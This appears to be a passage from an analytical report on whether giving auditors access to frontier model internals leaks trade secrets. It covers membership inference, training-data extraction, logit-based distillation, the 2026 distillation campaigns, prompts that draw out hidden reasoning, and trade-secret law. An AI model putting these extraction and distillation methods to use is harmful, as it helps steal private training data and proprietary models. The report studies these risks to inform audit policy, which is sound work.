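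An auditor could also calculate a gradient from two successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. In the simplest form of training, each weight changes by the learning rate times its gradient. If the learning rate is 0.01 and a weight falls from 0.500 to 0.498, its gradient was 0.2. Shrikanth and colleagues get their gradients this way. The calculation is harder with Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update according to its past gradients. Developers also tend to save checkpoints many steps apart, so the difference between two checkpoints combines updates from many batches.

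Adam's own records, the optimiser state, may be more revealing than the checkpoints. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradients. With the usual settings, it updates the average at every step by

m(new) = 0.9 × m(old) + 0.1 × g

where g is the gradient for the latest batch. Someone with the averages from two successive steps can solve for g. If m goes from 0.50 to 0.47, then g = (0.47 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 0.2. A single optimiser state gives only a blend of recent batches. There seems to be no published attack that recovers text from either, but the arithmetic gives a developer good reason to treat successive optimiser states as stored gradients. They are also bulky. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* puts them at twice the size of the weights, or 560 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters at full precision.

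Activations saved during training carry the same risk. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, studied training in which different computers hold different layers and pass activations along. An attacker who owned one of the computers used public text and the public model, as it was before fine-tuning, to train a second model that turned activations back into text. While the victim fine-tuned GPT2-XL on a dataset of personal details, the attacker recovered 62 per cent of the email addresses exactly.

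Tests of a finished model's abilities don't need any of these files. An auditor investigating how the developer trained the model might ask for them, and the developer could supply weights from widely spaced checkpoints without the optimiser state.

### Testing whether a text was in the training set

An outsider without any of these records can still look for traces of the training data in the finished model. The simplest attack is membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training set. A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on, but it also has a low loss on text that is merely predictable, so the attacker has to distinguish the two cases.

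The strongest methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data involve training many reference models, some with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a training text above an unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When models saw each text once, as is common in pre-training, the best score was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the score for the largest model, with about 1 billion, was 0.553. Repetition made the attack easier, as training another model twice on half the data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

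Their attack used only the loss, which anyone with log-probabilities for the whole text can calculate. Researchers disagree about how much the weights and gradients would add. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived an optimal attack that needs only the loss. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still treats access to outputs as nearly as good as access to internals. But in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out that the 2019 derivation assumes an idealised form of training. They show that for ordinary training, the best attack also uses the gradient and the curvature of the loss. Their version of this attack beat earlier ones, though only in simple settings.

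In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) use gradients with less computation. They take one small step in the weights that makes the model worse at a given text, then measure how much its loss, logits and hidden state change. On models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, they report much better results than attacks based on loss. However, they first fine-tuned the models to memorise the training texts, and their unseen texts were false statements or facts from after the model's pre-training. The test may therefore partly have measured how plausible a statement was given the model's pre-training, so it isn't good evidence about what gradients would add for ordinary pre-training data.

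Customers who see only a model's text output can try membership inference too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that gives the model the start of a document, samples many continuations and compares them with the real continuation. The method matched or beat those that need the loss or logits. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that a similar attack on commercial models identified 42 per cent of training texts on average and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other texts.

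That score is hard to compare with Hayes and colleagues' much lower results because the tests were different. Hayes and colleagues warn that many earlier attacks looked successful because the unseen texts were newer than the training texts, so an attack could tell them apart by date. Even if the 42 per cent is accurate, the attack is of limited use when few of the candidate documents were in the training set. If 100 of 10,000 were, it would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag 495.

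Log-probabilities mainly save an auditor from having to draw many samples. Nobody has shown how much more an auditor would learn from gradients on a large commercial model. A rival who obtained the auditor's results could check whether the developer had trained on a particular source, but only if the rival already had a copy of it.

### Extracting memorised text

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and customers can look for these by prompting. An auditor who can see the model's log-probabilities can check a suspected passage much faster. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. The chance of generating the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so a customer would need nearly 200 attempts on average to see it. The auditor can run the passage through the model once and add up the log-probabilities. The auditor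 loses this advantage without a passage to check, because finding unknown text still requires generating it.

An attacker who sees the weights at several stages of training can recover more of the training data. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues found in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* that intermediate copies of a model could leak more than the final one, since models tend to forget early examples as training continues. Their attackers looked for personal details, such as phone numbers, in other participants' data. They reconstructed up to 63 per cent of the sensitive text by working on saved copies after training. Tampering with the weights during training raised this to 71 per cent.

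These rates are the best results, not averages, and they apply to models fine-tuned on the sensitive text. They don't show how much of a large commercial model's pre-training data anyone could extract. Membership inference doesn't give a good estimate either, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

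### Finding a substitute for the training data

A competitor may not need the developer's data if other data would train an equally good model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to look for such a substitute. The difference in weights shows the direction in which the training data moved the model. For each document in a large public collection, they computed the gradient and checked whether training on the document would move the model in the same direction. They then chose the 1,000 documents whose combined effect best matched that direction.

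The selection was tested by training a new model on it. The table compares the new model's perplexity with that of models trained on random documents, on the documents the attacked model predicted best, and on the true data. Lower perplexity is better.

| Task | Random | Most predictable | Chosen by gradients | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles (accuracy) | 66% | 63% | 80% | 88% |
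| Llama 3.2 3B on web text (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on web text (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

How much it helps to have the weights varies a good deal. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, choosing predictable documents, which requires only log-probabilities, worked almost as well as using gradients. But choosing predictable documents was worse than choosing at random for sorting news.

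In the Llama tests, the chosen documents were hardly more similar to the training data than random ones. The method therefore finds useful replacements without recovering the original text. It also needs the public collection to contain suitable documents, which is less likely when experts wrote the training data specially. Morris and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning sets of 10,000 examples and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

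The method uses gradients only for the last layer. An auditor who could record the final hidden states and logits of both versions could calculate both output matrices, and so might be able to try the method without the full weights.

### What developers can limit or measure

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single training example. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one example. For any result E that an attacker might look for, the training method M must satisfy

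Pr[M(D) gives E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) gives E] + δ

Here δ is a small probability of failure, not an error signal. A smaller ε means the one example makes less difference. Developers usually achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise at every training step.

The limit applies directly to membership inference. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unseen texts can detect at most about 14 per cent (5 × 2.72) of the training texts. With ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the limit has almost no practical effect.

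Strong protection makes models much less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best accuracy was 60 per cent with ε near 1 and a little over 80 per cent with ε near 8, compared with more than 99 per cent without differential privacy. The loss of accuracy may be different for language models. Attacks designed to test the guarantee have come within 30 per cent of the theoretical ε, so developers can't assume that the real leak is far smaller.

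The standard guarantee of differential privacy holds even if the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, which makes it useful when an audit includes checkpoints. It doesn't cover gradients saved before the developer added the noise. It protects individual examples, not the dataset as a whole. An auditor could still learn that a developer trained mostly on computer code, because removing one file would hardly change that. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to protecting people's records than to protecting a developer's choice of data.

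Developers who can't accept the loss of accuracy can at least measure which examples are most exposed. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, score each example by how unusual its gradient is:

score = gᵀS⁻¹g

where g is the example's gradient and S combines the gradients of the other examples with a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose five documents have the gradient (1, 0), a sixth has (0, 1), and the constant is 1. Each of the five scores 0.2, because four others push the model the same way. The sixth scores 1.

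An example's scores, summed over training, give an upper limit on how much the final weights can reveal about whether that example was in the dataset. Abdelghafar and colleagues calculated the scores during training with little extra computation, and found that they strongly predicted which passages an attacker could extract. A developer could use them before an audit to find the documents most at risk. But the scores don't reduce the leak, and the limit applies only to the final weights, not to stored gradients or optimiser states.

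## Whether copying a model by distillation needs more than its text

Text alone is enough for distillation. A rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model to give similar ones, and the large campaigns that American developers reported in 2026 worked this way. Probabilities make each answer more informative, so a rival that had them could use fewer queries. This matters for audits because an auditor may receive logits but sends far fewer queries than a competitor would.

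### What one answer teaches

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. In text-only distillation, the student reads a prompt and the teacher's answer, and tries to predict each token of the answer. If q is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher chose, the loss for that token is

−log q

Developers use the same loss to train models on ordinary text, so the rival needs only a file of prompts and answers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines this setting strictly. The rival has a fixed number of queries and can't see the teacher's logits, hidden states, gradients or training data. The goal is a student whose answers are hard to tell from the teacher's in a limited set of tests, rather than an exact copy.

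With full probabilities, the student can try to match the teacher on every token in the vocabulary, including those the teacher didn't choose. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, the loss is

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of France is" with the probabilities from the first example, while the student gives "Paris" too high a probability and the other two tokens equal probabilities. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down.

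| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the sampled token "Paris" | Push from full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.867 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.033 |
| Lyon | 0.117 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.067 |
| the | 0.016 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.034 |

Training on the sampled token raises the student's probability for "Paris" even further and lowers its probability for "Lyon", which is already too low. It also treats "Lyon" and "the" alike. The teacher's full probabilities correct all three errors at once. Because they give "Lyon" about seven times the probability of "the", the student can also learn that a French city is a more sensible mistake than an article.

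A student can get the same information from text as from the teacher's full probabilities, but it needs many samples. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, the average gradient from the sampled tokens would equal the gradient from the full probabilities. Estimating the probability of "Lyon" to within about a tenth of its value would take roughly 750 answers. Real students need far fewer answers per prompt because they learn from many different prompts, and other sentences also show that Lyon is a city in France.

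Customers who receive only the chosen token's log-probability learn how likely that token was, but not how the model distributed the remaining probability among the other tokens.

A rival with full probabilities can also soften them by raising the temperature. At temperature 2, "the" has a weight of 9 per cent in the loss instead of less than 2, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens. The loss becomes

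−T² Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)

where pᵢ(T) and qᵢ(T) are the two models' probabilities at temperature T. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², and the T² in front of the sum makes up for this. Anyone who has the log-probability of every token can do the softening later. A rival with only text would have to ask the provider for answers at a higher temperature, and those answers would be worse.

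A rival can train any student on the teacher's text, but the teacher's probabilities are harder to use because they refer to the teacher's vocabulary, and the rival's model usually splits text into different tokens. If the teacher treats "Lyon" as one token and the student splits it into "Ly" and "on", the rival has to convert the probabilities before using them.

### How much probabilities help

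The best-known measurement comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who trained a speech recognition model on 3 per cent of a dataset in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. With ordinary labels, the model classified 44.5 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly. With probabilities from a teacher model trained on the whole dataset, it reached 57.0 per cent, close to the 58.9 per cent that ordinary labels gave with the whole dataset.

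*Gemma 2* (Google's Gemma team, 2024) reports a similar comparison for language models. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained just to predict the next token and 67.7 when trained to match a larger model's probabilities.

Both experiments compare training on the teacher's probabilities with training on labels or text from other sources. A student that trains on the teacher's own answers already gets part of the benefit, so the results probably overstate what logits would add for a rival that has those answers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) blurs the difference between text and logits by citing a method called MiniLLM as evidence that capable models can be cloned from instructions and responses alone, although MiniLLM also uses the teacher's token probabilities.

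Logits can also give the student part of the teacher's weights. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, recover the output matrix from leaked logits, much as Carlini and colleagues did, and then train a student to replace the remaining layers. Recovering the matrix took fewer than 10,000 queries. A six-layer student had a perplexity about 7 per cent higher than its six-layer teacher's.

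The student still has to learn everything the layers below the matrix compute, and a six-layer teacher has few abilities for it to copy. The experiment shows that the two attacks work together on a small model, but it is weak evidence about a commercial one.

### What rivals collected in 2026

The largest known attempts at distillation used Anthropic's Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 700 per account.

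In a June letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) dates the letter to 10 June and names Senators Scott and Warren as its recipients. In September, Anthropic published a much higher count, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day (Jayaprakash, 2026, for Reuters).

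| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period or date of report | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies on political topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, image analysis |
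| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Claude's capabilities in general |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Improvements to its Qwen models |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts shouldn't be added. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives the report's total as nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, so Alibaba accounted for about three quarters of the exchanges.

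Anthropic alleges that some of these exchanges came from live conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek were having with their own customers, rather than from questions written to extract a skill. The two companies allegedly passed the conversations to Claude and kept its answers as training data. This would have given them realistic prompts for free, but it would also have exposed the customers, some of whose messages contained sensitive information.

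According to Anthropic, the rivals also used Claude's answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from scores, and not only as text to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to guide this training, and other prompts asked Claude to invent tasks for it. A grade is only a token or two long, but it can be more useful to a developer than a page of text. Logits would make it slightly more precise. If Claude gave a probability of 0.3 to a grade of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the developer could use the average, 7.9. A developer without logits could get nearly the same number by asking several times and averaging the grades.

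Other American companies have reported smaller or less detailed cases. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in February, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Just Security treats this disclosure as corroborating Anthropic's account.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation official in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The skills the companies sought included software engineering, mathematics, legal work, customer service and creative writing.

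None of the accusations mentions logits. Anthropic doesn't appear to offer log-probabilities, so the 200 million exchanges with Claude must have been text. Companies with large research budgets evidently think text is worth collecting on this scale.

### Hidden reasoning

But the kind of text matters. Most leading models reason before they answer, and providers often show customers only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, calls the hidden text protected reasoning, "the model's internal record for working through a task". The company had found a campaign to make its models write it out where the user could read it.

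The campaign against OpenAI began in the first week of July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. This was small compared with the campaign against Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which at its peak produced 16,000 exchanges in about eight minutes. The operators of the OpenAI campaign presumably thought each piece of hidden reasoning was worth much more than an ordinary answer.

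OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues that a model's exact reasoning needs protection partly because it could pass on hacking skills to another model. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) summarises the company's experiment on coding and defensive security, in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

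Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, whereas a real rival would go on to train its model with reinforcement learning. When they added that step, data that customers can easily get from current APIs improved a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

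The two results may be compatible. OpenAI compared exact reasoning with high-level summaries, and used only light reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues consider data good enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. A rival can ask for such data directly. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain step by step how it might have arrived at a finished answer. Exact reasoning therefore seems to reduce the training a rival needs, but it may be unnecessary for a rival that can afford more training.

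A few reasoning records can improve a student model substantially if it is already good. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected answers with full reasoning from a Google model for just 1,000 difficult questions. After fine-tuning on them, an open model with 32 billion parameters solved 50 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 27 per cent. The student had probably learned most of the mathematics in its earlier training, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length. The size of a dataset alone is therefore a poor guide to its value.

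### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate, but they object to companies using it on a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms of service. Such a breach does not settle whether the practice also violates trade secret law.

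Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment by then. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's progress.

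The evidence for who ran the campaigns is uneven. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and request records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but its February post doesn't include the records. OpenAI blames people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence and declined to share more, citing security.

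It is even harder to say how much the copied answers helped. The American agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it helps China's developers stay close behind the leaders. Anthropic says their advances depend "in significant part" on American models, a claim that also supports its case for restricting chip exports to China. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies could run it.

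The strongest version of the claim is open to doubt. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 150 million tokens. The company says it pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Distilled answers could still matter in fine-tuning, which uses far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model, and they became much better at reasoning. But a company with 150,000 answers would still have to build a strong model before the answers were of much use.

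The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. The list would make more sense for later versions of V3. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anyone can run it and read every logit and activation, so using it is weak evidence of stealing secrets.

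*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), from the company CTGT, found that a model trained on its own answers did as well in financial reasoning as one trained on answers from a stronger Chinese model. Some of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from practising on a large set of worked examples, whichever model wrote them. The student of the Chinese model also didn't pick up its teacher's censorship of sensitive topics, which suggests that a student learns mainly what its training prompts cover. But the experiment covered only one specialised skill, so it doesn't show that a rival could train a model to code like Claude without using Claude's answers.

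### What an audit's files could teach a student

Audits have no standard size, but the lie-detector tests by Goyal and colleagues used at most 3,000 queries per model. DeepSeek allegedly made 50 times as many queries, Moonshot more than 1,000 times as many and Alibaba about 50,000 times as many. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign would have made 3,000 queries in about a minute and a half.

Logits would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. Suppose, generously, that they helped a language model as much as the teacher's probabilities helped the speech model in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. Each query with logits would then be equivalent to about 33 with text alone, and the 3,000 queries to about 100,000. That is about the size of the campaign Google reported, and less than a thousandth the size of Alibaba's.

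A rival could buy that much text. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, 100,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost $2,500, plus about $100 if each prompt were 100 tokens long. On this assumption, stealing the logits from the audit would save the rival less than $3,000. The saving could be larger if the provider closed the rival's accounts before the rival had collected all the text, but companies have collected much more text than this in the campaigns against Claude.

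If an automated audit ran 100,000 queries and saved the full logits for every token, the same multiplier would make its files equivalent to 3.3 million text-only exchanges, about as many as Anthropic attributes to Moonshot in February. That much text would cost roughly $87,000. A serious competitor could easily afford this, but the collection would no longer be trivial, and a developer would have good reason to ask whether the auditor needs to keep all the logits.

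An audit's usefulness for distillation depends on what the auditor asks and how long the answers are, as well as on the number of questions. Test prompts about deception, sabotage or dangerous knowledge wouldn't teach a student model to write software, and a safety test may repeat almost the same question hundreds of times. An audit of coding ability would produce more useful material because its tasks resemble those the accused companies sought. It could also produce more text, since a single coding task can run to 100,000 tokens. At that length, 500 tasks would contain 50 million tokens, more than 30 times the text in 3,000 short answers.

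Distillation also requires a capable starting model and enough computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the result depends partly on how many outputs a rival obtains and partly on the computing power available to train the new model. A company with a capable model and enough computing power could use a few thousand well-chosen answers to improve a narrow skill, as the mathematics experiment showed, but it couldn't produce a general copy of the teacher from them, even with logits.

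The raw reasoning in an audit's files is likely to be more valuable to a rival than the logits. A rival can replace missing logits by buying more text, but providers don't sell raw reasoning, and a thousand good examples of it may be enough to be useful. METR has already seen raw chains of thought from four developers. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a rival without the exact reasoning could compensate with approximate reasoning and more training, though OpenAI's experiment suggests that having the exact reasoning would still give the rival a head start.

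Yet reasoning is text, and Charnock and colleagues count access to it as black-box access. A developer that refused to share logits because of distillation, but let auditors take away thousands of raw chains of thought, would be protecting the less valuable material. The same is true of answers from a helpful-only model, because customers can't buy its replies to questions about weapons or hacking, and a student model could be trained on them without any probabilities.

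## Which model assets are trade secrets, and which an audit reaches

Developers describe many things as trade secrets, from a model's parameter count to the recipe for its training data. Some of these are worth far more to a competitor than others. The most valuable after the weights are probably the developer's methods for choosing data and training models. Auditors learn about those methods mainly from documents and staff.

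### The legal test

The federal definition in the United States is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), which Congress revised in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The European definition is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or Trade Secrets Directive. Both set three conditions:

- The information must be secret. In the US, it must not be generally known to others who could profit from it, or "readily ascertainable through proper means". In the EU, it must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information.
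- Its secrecy must give it commercial value, which may be only potential.
- The holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Before 2016, the American definition of a trade secret depended on what "the public" could find out. It now depends on what someone who could profit from the information could find out, and a rival's researchers can learn far more from an API than most people can. Information that competitors can readily work out by proper means isn't a trade secret, so the law takes some account of what customers can already obtain. After Carlini and colleagues found a way to measure a model's width for $2, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the width was hard to ascertain, at least until it changed its API. The argument would be easier to make now that estimating a width takes hundreds of billions of tokens.

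A collection of public facts can be a trade secret. The American definition covers compilations, and the European one covers information whose "precise configuration and assembly" is secret. A developer can therefore protect its choice of training documents even if every document is on the public web.

A few activations from a test prompt would probably have no commercial value of their own. But the Directive also forbids unauthorised copying of files "from which the trade secret can be deduced". If the weights could be calculated from activations that an auditor copied without permission, the copying could be unlawful even if the auditor never calculated them.

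### Customers and auditors under the law

American law excludes reverse engineering from its list of improper means. According to the American Bar Association's handbook *Reverse Engineering* (2017), courts accept it even when the maker used trade secrets to build the product. The Directive likewise allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession.

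Terms of service complicate this for API customers. According to the Directive's preamble, a contract can forbid reverse engineering, although national law may limit such contracts. In the US, improper means of acquiring a trade secret include breaching a duty to maintain secrecy. A customer who agrees not to train a competing model hasn't necessarily agreed to keep the API's answers secret, so training one would breach the contract but might not be misappropriation.

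American law also counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. If rivals used thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic alleges, they may have met that definition. Anthropic would still have to show that they acquired a secret, even though it sells similar answers to ordinary customers.

Auditors are in a different position because they receive information under an agreement. Suppose an auditor gets full logits for a safety test, calculates the output matrix from them and gives it to a rival. The calculation is a form of reverse engineering, but the auditor had agreed to limits on how it could use the logits. Both legal systems forbid disclosing or using a secret in breach of such a duty. The rival could be liable too if it knew, or had reason to know, where the matrix came from. To avoid an argument about whether the calculation was lawful, the developer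 could add a term to the agreement that bans reconstructing the model.

Sharing a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end its protection, since such agreements are one of the usual reasonable steps to keep information secret. Under the Directive, an auditor may lawfully acquire trade secrets during an audit that the law requires, but must still obey any duty of confidentiality. Voluntary audits like METR's depend mainly on the contract.

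### Distillation and prompts in court

Copyright gives developers little help against distillation. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that most copyright offices don't recognise AI outputs as works of human authorship. An American appeals court took the same view of authorship in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. If nobody owns copyright in a model's answers, training another model on them infringes no copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or functional processes, and distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its code.

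Trade secret law may give developers more protection against people who collect a model's answers in bulk. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company's competitors had used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from its website. Anyone could get a single quote, but an American appeals court held that collecting so many could still be misappropriation, because together they could reveal the secret database behind them. A developer could make the same argument about millions of answers from its model. The comparison isn't exact, because each quote came directly from the database, while a model's answers don't contain its weights.

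In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had posed as a health professional and tricked OpenEvidence's model into revealing its system prompt. The complaint shows that OpenEvidence thought its prompt was worth defending, but it isn't evidence that a prompt meets the legal test for a trade secret.

### Weights and how fast their value fades

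Someone with a model's weights has the whole product and can run it without paying for the training. Much of that advantage depends on how soon others can get an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay for models whose weights anyone can download, comparing each with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index of capabilities.

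| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who stole Fable's weights on release day would have had a 64-day lead over anyone who waited for Kimi. By this measure, a closed model's weights would be worth very little after a year.

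Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking and computer security, so stolen weights would stay valuable for longer to someone who wanted those skills.

The weights could be worth more than these gaps suggest. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief who could steal every new model would always be ahead. If some open-weight developers caught up by distilling closed models, as American companies allege, the short gaps may partly reflect copying.

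### Architecture and training data

Running an open-weight model requires knowing its architecture, so developers publish it with the weights. Competitors can therefore study the designs of models only a few months behind the best. The secret part of a closed model's architecture is how it differs from those designs, and whether the differences helped.

Developers are much less open about data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi from open-source ones such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also release the training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

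Companies that give away their weights still keep the data recipe secret, which suggests that they value it highly. But they may have other reasons, such as the risk of copyright claims over the documents they used.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the value of data and model design by training small models with different combinations of public datasets and public model recipes from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using 2025 data instead of 2019 data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, while the newest model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

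If the gains were spread evenly over the six years, a one-year lead in data would save about a third of the computing power, and a one-year lead in model recipes about a fifth. A three-month lead would save roughly 10 per cent for data and 5 per cent for recipes, or about $100 million and $50 million on a hypothetical $1 billion training run. The recipes included training settings as well as architecture, so architecture alone would save less.

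A stolen data recipe would probably also work with a rival's own architecture. In the experiment, the benefits of better data and better recipes were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think model research helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure. They didn't test synthetic data, which Microsoft listed among its trade secrets.

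### Training methods and hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are training settings that the developer chooses, such as the learning rate and batch size. Training methods also include the order of training stages, the design of reinforcement learning tasks and the ways engineers keep a long run from failing. A competitor who learned which of these worked could skip many expensive experiments.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. If better methods account for most of the improvement, leaking them could harm a developer more than leaking its model's dimensions. However, "algorithmic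 progress" is a broad term that often includes better data.

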